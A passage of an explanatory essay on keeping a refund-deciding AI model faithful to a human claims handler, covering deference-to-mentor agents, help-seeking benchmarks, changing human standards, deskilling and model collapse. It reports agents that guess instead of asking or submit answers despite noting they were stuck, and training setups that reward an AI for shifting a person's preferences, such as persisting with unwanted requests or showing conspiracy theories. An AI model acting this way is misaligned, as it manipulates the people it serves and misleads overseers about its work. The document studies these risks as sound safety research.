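The rule is restrictive. With the figures in the table, a model that approved 90% of bank-statement requests would be 1.35 nats from the cautious anchor, even if the handler herself approves exactly 90%. When the plausible guesses disagree completely, the anchor gives every action a probability of zero, so the model may not take any of them. The model must then be able to decline to act, and someone must be available to take over.

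Some improvements would also become impossible. The handler always refused requests like the one about the cracked teapot, so the cautious anchor gives approval a probability of zero, which makes the penalty for approving infinite. The model also has no reason to ask her about such requests, since she always refused them.

Nobody has tested the proposal, because nobody knows how to build a workable version of this imitator. A group of separately trained clones might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend using such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every serious possibility.

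### An agent that assumes the worst

An imitator can at best match its operator, apart from avoiding the operator's slips. Cohen and Hutter had earlier designed an agent that pursues a reward and may outperform its mentor, the person it can ask to decide for it (*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, 2020). The agent applies the same caution to its beliefs about the world.

The agent keeps many possible descriptions of how the world responds to its actions. It selects the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. Suppose it selects three descriptions of the refund business. Deciding as the handler does scores 0.80 under all three. A new fraud check scores 0.95 under two, but 0.30 under the third, in which it drives away honest customers. The agent decides as the handler does, because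 the worst result of doing so is 0.80, compared with 0.30 for the fraud check.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it needs the mentor to show it what is possible. Before each decision, it picks one description of the world and one of the mentor at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks they are, and estimates the score that mentor would get in that world. It lets the real mentor decide if that estimated score beats its own worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case score is zero.

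Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They also prove that a designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will almost certainly never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if the designer never thought of that event. As with the imitator, the proofs assume that one of the agent's descriptions is true, and the agent is far too slow to run.

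For the shop, the guarantee would cover deleting accounts if the handler has never done that. It wouldn't cover the pointless requests for photographs, because she sometimes asked for photographs herself. "At least as good as the mentor" is measured by the reward, which rises when customers give up on their claims.

Asking can't always make an agent safe. Its chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake is the product of its chances at each decision, so 99.9% per decision falls to about 37% over 1,000 decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in the usual mathematical sense, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In a follow-up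 paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts if the situation is close to one the mentor has already dealt with, and otherwise asks.

### How robots decide when to ask

Robotics researchers have built rougher versions of these ideas, mostly to reduce the expert's work in DAgger. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes several. EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger train a few policies on the same job and ask the expert when the policies disagree too much. RNDAgger instead measures how unfamiliar a situation is. It trains one network to predict the output of another that has random, fixed parameters. The predictions are accurate in situations like those in training and poor elsewhere, so a large error suggests the situation is new.

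Another method is meant to be more convenient for the expert. It starts asking questions when the estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda report that the expert answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

In other systems, a person watches the robot and takes over when something looks wrong. Cohen and Hutter see a risk in relying on this, because a person whose own actions would never lead to disaster may still fail to recognise a series of actions that does. For example, the handler might watch the model ask for a clearer photograph and see no reason to stop it.

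*ASkDAgger* (2025) calculates its threshold from the success rate that the developer wants. If the expert is always right, the system fails only when the robot is wrong and doesn't ask. Suppose the refund model would get 100 of every 1,000 requests wrong and the shop wants 98% right. At most 20 of those errors can go uncaught, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch the other 80. The method also sometimes asks at random, which catches some of the errors made when the robot's measured uncertainty was low.

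Those hidden errors are the main weakness of disagreement as a test. If five clones trained on the same log all learned to refuse late on Fridays, they would agree with each other and none would ask the operator. The theoretical imitator avoids this only because it considers every possible rule, including those that training would never have found.

### How sure is sure enough?

Language-model agents usually decide for themselves whether to ask, so their judgement of their own accuracy matters a great deal. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, start from a simple comparison of costs. If the model is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) times the cost of an error on average, while asking always costs some of the person's time. The model should therefore act only if

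p ≥ 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If the handler's time costs the shop £3 per request and a wrong decision costs £60, the model should decide only when it is at least 95% sure.

Researchers tested eight language models on real decisions that people had made about loans, hotel bookings, films and offensive comments. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. In most tests, the researchers also told the model how accurate a simple prediction method was for cases of that kind.

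The models needed very different levels of stated accuracy before they would act. GPT-5-mini acted about half the time when the stated accuracy was only 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano needed about 91% to act as often. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because underestimates of up to 38 percentage points on loans offset overestimates of up to 27 on comments.

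Telling a model that an error was four times as bad as asking helped if the model also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini then chose correctly between acting and asking 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on worked calculations raised its score to almost 100%, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But when the researchers took away the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%, because the model had learned to do the calculation but not to judge how likely it was to be wrong, so it made up a figure. A shop could supply the accuracy figure from its own checks, for instance by recording how often the handler overturns the model's decisions on electrical goods.

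### Agents that guess instead of asking

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they need help. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five important facts in each. In one task, the agent has to count "quick" pit stops in motor races without a definition of "quick". Most of the gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. The agent can ask a simulated colleague for help at any time, but the colleague answers only questions about the gaps.

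The models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts, but 4–24% when they had to ask for them. On the database tasks, the models failed in different ways.

| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
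| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

Being able to ask made little difference to the GPT models because they mostly formed a wrong belief and carried on with it. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed problems more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A confidence threshold would not have helped the GPT models, since they gave no sign of doubt. Claude mainly needed to act on the doubt it had already expressed.

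Newer models score much higher. By December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent can almost never pass a task without getting the missing facts, so much of this gain probably comes from models getting better at asking. The best agents still fail about a fifth of the tasks.

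Training can directly improve a model's habit of asking questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database work or programming also improved its questions in the other, so it seems to have learned something general about noticing gaps.

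Instructions are less dependable. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents that rarely asked by default. Firm instructions to ask and a better tool for asking raised the share of tasks solved from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code tended to infer the answer from the existing code instead of asking, and it improved when the researchers forbade that. An instruction from the shop such as "ask the handler if unsure" could therefore work well with one model and do little with another.

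Agents do ask in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the results, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Counting its questions can't show whether it is, because the count leaves out the times it should have asked and didn't.

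### When the operator can't answer in time

All these methods assume that somebody is free to reply. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). So many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

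Christiano had already asked in the 2021 discussion whether cautious systems might all stop at the same moment. Requests for help are likely to come in bursts, because whatever makes one case unfamiliar usually affects many others. If the model gets 1,000 refund requests a day and passes on 4%, the handler gets 40, which she can manage. But if the shop starts selling phones and a faulty batch comes back in the first week, she might get several hundred a day, all of a kind that is new to her too.

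The shop therefore has to decide in advance what the model does while it waits for an answer. A refund can usually wait a day, which is safer than letting the model guess. A car in the middle of a junction can't wait that long, and stopping can itself do harm.

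## What if the operator's standards change, or the operator stops doing the work?

Asking the claims handler about a doubtful request helps only if she can still give a good answer. So far, her standard has stayed the same while the model drifted from it. But her standard may change as she watches the model work, and she may get worse at the job once she rarely does it. The shop's log, which used to record her decisions, will increasingly record the model's.

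### People work out their standards by judging

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for checking large numbers of language-model outputs. An AI suggests criteria, the user edits them and marks some outputs good or bad, and the tool looks for automatic checks that match those marks. Nine software practitioners tried the tool on a model that picked out named things, such as companies, from tweets.

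The participants needed criteria before they could mark outputs, but they discovered their criteria by marking. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. One twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

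Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the matter, because the criteria depended on which outputs people happened to see. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more essays, and to courts, which never finish defining their terms. Their study was small, though, and the task wasn't the participants' own. A handler with years of experience probably has much more settled criteria for kettles.

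The finding applies better to things the model does that she never did. She had no opinion about asking every customer for a second, clearer photograph until the model started doing it. If the shop trains the model on her ratings from the first week, those ratings may reflect a view that she revises in the third week.

Experts also judge the same work differently when they see it again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six ideas from an AI and one based on a published paper. The idea based on the paper was the same in both rounds, but nobody told the participants it would be repeated.

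The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of about 4.4 points would be good evidence that a particular person had changed their mind. The weight participants gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly.

The team also tuned an AI judge to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea had gone up by 0.44, so the researchers concluded that the tuning had produced no lasting gain. That conclusion is uncertain because it depends on subtracting a shift that may be chance, and the corrected result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.8 points to a gain of about 0.5. The study provides firmer evidence of how much one expert's rating of the same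 idea can vary within a month.

The shop would need to know whether its handler's verdicts vary randomly around a steady standard or whether her standard has changed. Asking her more often averages out random variation, but if her standard has changed, adding more of her old verdicts will only reinforce the outdated standard in the model.

General priorities seem to last longer than verdicts on particular cases. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread instructions for an ideal AI that they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that the instructions still represented their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, so the figure may overstate how stable their preferences were. But it fits the Duke result and further supports collecting the handler's reasons along with her decisions.

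### A model that changes the person it serves

The model may also change the operator's standards. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train an AI to satisfy a person without accounting for this possibility. In their framework, a person has a different scoring rule in each state of mind, and the AI's actions can change that state of mind.

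Suppose the handler rates the refund model's work every week, and the shop trains the model to raise the total over a year. There are at least two totals the shop could use:

total by current standards = sum over weeks t of R_t(the model's work in week t)

total by the first standard = sum over weeks t of R_0(the model's work in week t)

R_t is the rule by which she rates the work in week t, and R_0 is the rule she started with. Suppose she dislikes the needless requests for photographs and rates them −1 a week. After ten weeks she has come to see them as ordinary thoroughness and rates them +1. Under R_t, a model that keeps making the requests scores −10 and then +42 over a year, for a total of 32, while a model that never makes them scores 0. Training on these ratings would favour persisting until she accepts the requests, although nobody at the shop wanted that and the model needn't be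 aware of it.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. The AI loses 100 points the first time it does so, because Bob hates it. But that first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the AI gains 100 points each time it shows him more. If the AI acts more than twice, it scores highest by continuing to show him the theories. The researchers argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this way of scoring, since they score each click by the user's preferences at the time.

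Rating everything by the first standard would solve the problem with the photographs, which would now score −52 over the year, but it would also lock in her mistakes. If the shop fixed the scoring rule while she still counted the fourteen days from dispatch, the model would keep losing points for the cracked teapot long after she had seen that the approval was right. Carroll and colleagues call this general problem "reward lock-in". Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the outset, including his unhealthy habits of thought, and then encourages habits that he would otherwise have come to question.

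Training the model to look less far ahead can help. In the photograph example, the model gains from wearing the handler down only if training counts at least 21 weeks of ratings. But the researchers show that a short horizon can create other reasons to influence people. They also compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change. Each definition either rewarded influence that the person might not want or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

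Behaviour cloning doesn't create this incentive, because it only matches decisions the handler has already made. A clone can still change her by accident. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a study in which people talked to an AI for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal conversations, the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. It rose from 24.9% to 34.4% among those assigned to open-ended conversations, and hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal ones.

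That experiment measured whom people want to talk to, not what they regard as good work. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites evidence closer to the workplace that generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike, and argues that this changes a field's shared sense of what is good enough. After reading a few thousand of the model's letters, the handler may forget that she used to write warmer ones.

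### When the operator stops practising

Even if her standard stays the same, she may lose the ability to apply it. The best-known evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. A common measure of their skill is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The clinics used the AI only on some days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before it arrived and 648 from the three months after.

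The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that busier or more tired doctors might find less. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits. The clinics with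 the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after a good spell. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the other measures, which didn't fall significantly. This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth (from 0.54 to 0.43), as did the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance for the average. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, did stay the same.

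A less noticed result of the study is that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations when the AI was on, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for their lost attention. But a change in the patients or the workload would also have lowered the detection rate, with or without the AI.

In a letter of the same title to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else, and that this is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed proper trials.

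In a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

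| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days when the AI was off |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after the AI had gone |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after the AI had gone |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The trial doesn't quite contradict the Polish study, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is permanently removed. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

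A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer in design to the Polish one. The hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline. The study wasn't randomised either, and doctors may have improved enough over the three years to hide a loss of skill. A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right for colonoscopy.

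Evidence from other tasks is stronger but covers shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. Those who had an AI and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who never had one. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which later performance depended more on how much people had still reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked the AI for help. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cautions that people who have just lost a tool may do badly because they are annoyed or need time to adjust. It also distinguishes losing a skill from never acquiring it. Never acquiring the skill is the greater danger for anyone the shop hires after the model takes over.

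The closest parallel to the handler may be the accountants in an older study described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). They had used an automated system without AI for more than ten years. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations unaided. A handler who receives 40 of the day's 1,000 requests does a much smaller share of the work herself. Those 40 are also the strange ones, so she may lose her sense of what an ordinary request looks like. She could still know that honest customers should get their money but miss a misread bank statement that she would once have caught. Every method that relies on her corrections or answers then becomes less effective, even though the model hasn't changed.

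Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it. The shop could do this by giving the handler a random tenth of all requests to decide without a suggestion from the model. She would keep in practice, and the shop would get the fresh demonstrations it also needs.

### When the log fills with the model's own decisions

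A year after the refund model starts work, it has made most of the decisions in the shop's log. If the shop retrains on the latest records, the new model learns mostly from the old model's decisions rather than the operator's. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to the danger of doing this repeatedly. The result is called model collapse, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines as the gradual decline of models that repeatedly train on their own output. The paper attributes this decline mainly to the loss of a little more information about the real data each time.

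Suppose each new model agrees with the one before it on 98% of requests, and no later model undoes an error. After ten generations, agreement with the handler is 0.98^10, or about 82%. A shop that retrains every three months would reach that point in two and a half years, though each round of tests would show 98% agreement with the previous model. Errors do sometimes cancel out, as when one model wrongly refuses a request and the next miscopies the refusal as an approval. But even if a second error on the same request always restored the handler's decision, agreement would still be only about 83%.

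Rare decisions disappear sooner. Suppose the handler makes a certain exception for bereaved customers once in 40,000 requests, and each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training records. A fresh batch of 40,000 decisions then has a 37% chance of containing no such exception, and once a batch has none, the next model can't learn it. The exception has about an 84% chance of vanishing by the tenth generation. Common decisions can disappear even faster if the software always takes the likelier action. The first model then approves even the kettle-like requests that the handler refused, so the second model's training records contain no refusals.

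Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on discarding the human data. Collapse no longer occurred when each new model trained on the original data and everything the earlier models had produced.

We can roughly estimate the difference by assuming that each generation adds the same number of records to the pile, and that for each kind of request the new model copies one record from the pile at random, with 98% accuracy.

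| Generation | Agreement with the handler, training only on the last model's decisions | Agreement with the handler, training on the whole pile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% |
| 10 | 82% | 94% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

By the tenth generation, only a tenth of the records are the handler's own, yet they prevent most of the damage. Real training may do better than this because it averages over many records instead of copying one.

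The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because they tested different procedures. Replacing human data with a model's output causes collapse, and keeping the human data largely prevents it. Researchers now debate how much human data each round needs and how best to mix it with model output. A shop that still has its 40,000 original records can easily avoid collapse in the strict sense.

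But those records preserve the handler's old standard along with her good judgement. They contain no phones, and they count the fourteen days from dispatch. Keeping them stops the model from drifting away from how she used to decide, but doesn't help it match how she decides now. For that, the shop needs new decisions from her, which are harder to collect than they seem. If her screen already shows the model's suggestion and a button to accept it, her acceptances will partly reflect that suggestion. Van de Sande and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to defer to an AI even when it is wrong. The log should at least mark which decisions she made before seeing the model's suggestion.

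### Which version of the operator should count?

The shop can hold the model to the standards recorded in the handler's old log, the standards she applies today, or the standards she would choose if she had time to think it over. These may require different things of the model.

Nothing the model does can change the recorded handler, which is a great advantage. Anyone can check the model against the log, even after she leaves. She also did the work every day, so she was in full practice when she made her decisions. But the log includes her hurried Friday refusals and each month becomes less relevant to what the shop sells, so a model held strictly to it would keep refusing the teapot indefinitely.

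Today's handler has seen the phones, the latest fraud and the delivery date on the teapot. She also has to answer for the work, so it would be odd for the shop to overrule her on the basis of her own files from two years ago. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who tells her AI to refuse any future request of hers for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. If the AI refuses, it puts the wishes of her past self above those of the person she is now. But today's handler may be out of practice, her verdicts vary from week to week, and the model may have worn down her standards. If it has, following her current wishes rewards the model for doing so.

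A standard she would endorse on reflection answers the most objections in principle. It leaves out the Friday refusals and accepts the teapot. It also lets us distinguish a change of mind from habituation, because we can ask whether she would approve of how her view changed. She would be glad to have learned about the delivery date, but presumably less glad to find she had stopped noticing the requests for photographs.

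But nobody can observe this standard. Someone has to decide what Alice should read, how long she should think and who should question her, and different choices may give different answers. Reflection may not settle much either, since Alice could think hard on both occasions and stand by both decisions. Having the model estimate what she would conclude brings back the problems of the approval-directed agent.

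It is probably most workable to let today's handler set the standard and to use the old records to question her. Where her decisions now differ from her earlier ones, the shop can show her both and ask why. If she says the courier's date is fairer, the shop should update the standard and label or remove the old refusals before the next round of training. If she can't say, or says only that this is how it's done now, the shop has some reason to suspect that the model has influenced her, and to leave the standard alone until she has handled a few weeks of such requests herself. Courts revise their standards in much the same way, by giving reasons for departing from an earlier decision.

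This takes some of her time, and it works only while she is there. After she leaves, the shop can appoint someone else to judge the model's work, but that person will apply their own standard. A successor who learned the job by watching the model may have no independent standard to judge it by.

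## How can anyone tell that the model has drifted?

The simplest way to check the refund model is to have the claims handler decide a sample of its past requests without seeing its decisions, then count the matches. A mismatch doesn't prove a fault, since the model may have made the better decision, as it did with the cracked teapot. The handler also wouldn't always match her own earlier decisions, so the shop has to know how consistent she is before it can tell drift from ordinary disagreement.

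### How consistent are people?

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured how consistently 1,052 American adults repeated their own answers. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then took a survey of social attitudes and a personality test, and played several games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, test and games. They gave the same answers on the survey 79.5% of the time.

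The researchers also had a language model predict each person's first answer to each question from various kinds of information, which never included that question's answer. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis of the prediction | Matches with the person's first answers | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
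| Age, sex and other demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The first version of the paper became known for its 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a ratio like those in the last column, not the share of answers the model got right. Dividing by a person's own consistency is fair, because nobody can expect a copy to predict answers the person gives almost at random, but it makes weak predictions look good. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% this way, without using any information about the individual. The best simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that rule's score and the person's own consistency.

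The simulations were worse at predicting people's choices in the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation was off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the group's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. What people said about themselves helped predict what they would say next, but not what they would do with money. A shop should therefore test its model on the handler's decisions, even if the model describes her principles perfectly.

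A model can agree with a person more often than that person agrees with their own earlier decisions, though researchers often treat this self-agreement as a ceiling. The handler approves eighty of every hundred requests like the one about the kettle. If her refusals among them are random, two of her decisions on the same request will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that approves them all will match her 80% of the time. Agreement above her own rate may only mean that the model always takes the likelier action.

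### This handler, or handlers in general?

A model can also agree with the handler often because most people would make the same decision. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using "digital twins", language models given one person's past answers and asked to reply as that person would. They gave each twin its human's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both in 19 studies, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article.

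Accuracy was one minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin's answer was 6, the accuracy was 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, models given nothing about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. Most of the twins' gain over random answers therefore came from general patterns in how people answer.

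Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models and 0.08 for the models with no personal information, so the personal data helped only a little. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where a low average error often meant only that the model had stayed close to typical scores.

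Park and colleagues got a better result than Peng's team with their richest simulations, which matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Their simulations based on demographics matched the generic simulation more often (75%) than the person (61%). The questions may explain part of the difference between the two teams' results, because one set of survey answers is a good guide to another, and Peng's team deliberately chose questions on new topics.

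The shop can make a similar comparison by running the same requests through the general model it started from, without the handler's records, and looking at the cases where that model's decisions differ from hers. If a new version of the refund model matches the general model in more of those cases than the previous version did, it has lost some of what it learned from her, even if its overall agreement with her has barely changed.

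### Why 85% agreement can mean very little

Most refund requests are easy approvals, so two people who decided independently of each other would still agree on a lot of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose the handler and the model each approve 90% of requests and agree on 85%. By chance, both would approve 81% of requests (0.9 × 0.9) and both would refuse 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

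Out of 1,000 requests, their decisions look like this:

| | Model approves | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Handler approves | 825 | 75 |
| Handler refuses | 75 | 25 |

The model refuses only 25 of the 100 requests she would refuse, and it also refuses 75 customers she would pay. A program that approved every request would agree with her more often, on 90% of requests, though its kappa would be zero.

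Kappa can also mislead. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) warns that very uneven scores can make a version of kappa too high or too low, and reports a second measure beside it. Suppose the handler and the model agree on 99% of requests. Kappa is 0.98 if each approves half of the requests, but only 0.49 if each approves 99% of them. The shop should also look at the full table, because kappa gives equal weight to paying a fraudster and refusing an honest customer, which are different mistakes.

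### Lessons from marking essays

Exam boards have a longer history of checking whether a machine works to a human standard. Researchers usually compare a program's essay marks with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which squares the size of each disagreement, so that a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French-language exams, summarises a widely used set of conditions:

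- Weighted kappa between the program and human markers should be at least 0.70, the level at which the program accounts for about half of the variation in human marks.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers.
- The program's average mark should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

The board should also check the quality of the human marks before using them for comparison. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), which combines results from many studies, likewise uses human marks as a reference point but acknowledges that markers disagree with one another.

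The second condition is strict enough to exclude a model that meets the first. If two experienced handlers reach a kappa of 0.85 with each other, for example, a model that reaches 0.72 with them would fail it. The third condition is rather loose for refunds. With an approval rate of 90%, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the model's approval rate could differ by 4.5 percentage points and still pass. On 100,000 requests, that could mean 4,500 fewer refunds.

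In double marking, two people mark the same essay independently, and the board calls in another marker if their marks differ by more than a set amount. The shop could do the same with two handlers, or with one handler who sees some requests again a few weeks later. Human markers' standards also change. *RD Connections 21*, from the large American testing organisation ETS, describes "rater drift" as a tendency to apply inconsistent criteria over time, and notes that the essays someone has just marked can influence the next mark. Exam boards commonly slip essays with agreed marks into a marker's pile to catch this.

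A fixed set of old files would also help the shop work out what has changed. Every three months, the handler and the current model could each decide the same 200 requests, without seeing what either decided last time.

| Model on the old files | Handler on the old files | Agreement on new requests | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Lower | Retraining changed the model |
| Same | Changed | Lower | Her standard or her skill changed |
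| Same | Same | Lower | The requests changed |

"Same" has to allow for her usual inconsistency, which the first few rounds would measure. If her decisions have changed, the shop still has to ask her why, because reviewing can itself change what she expects of the model. The old files can show that the work has changed, but they can't test how well the model handles phones because they don't contain any.

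### What 300 clean cases can't rule out

Some mistakes are too serious to judge by average agreement, such as paying £900 to an obvious fraudster or deleting a customer's account to end a complaint. Suppose the handler reviews 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no such mistakes. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate would mean about 1,000 of these mistakes in 100,000 decisions.

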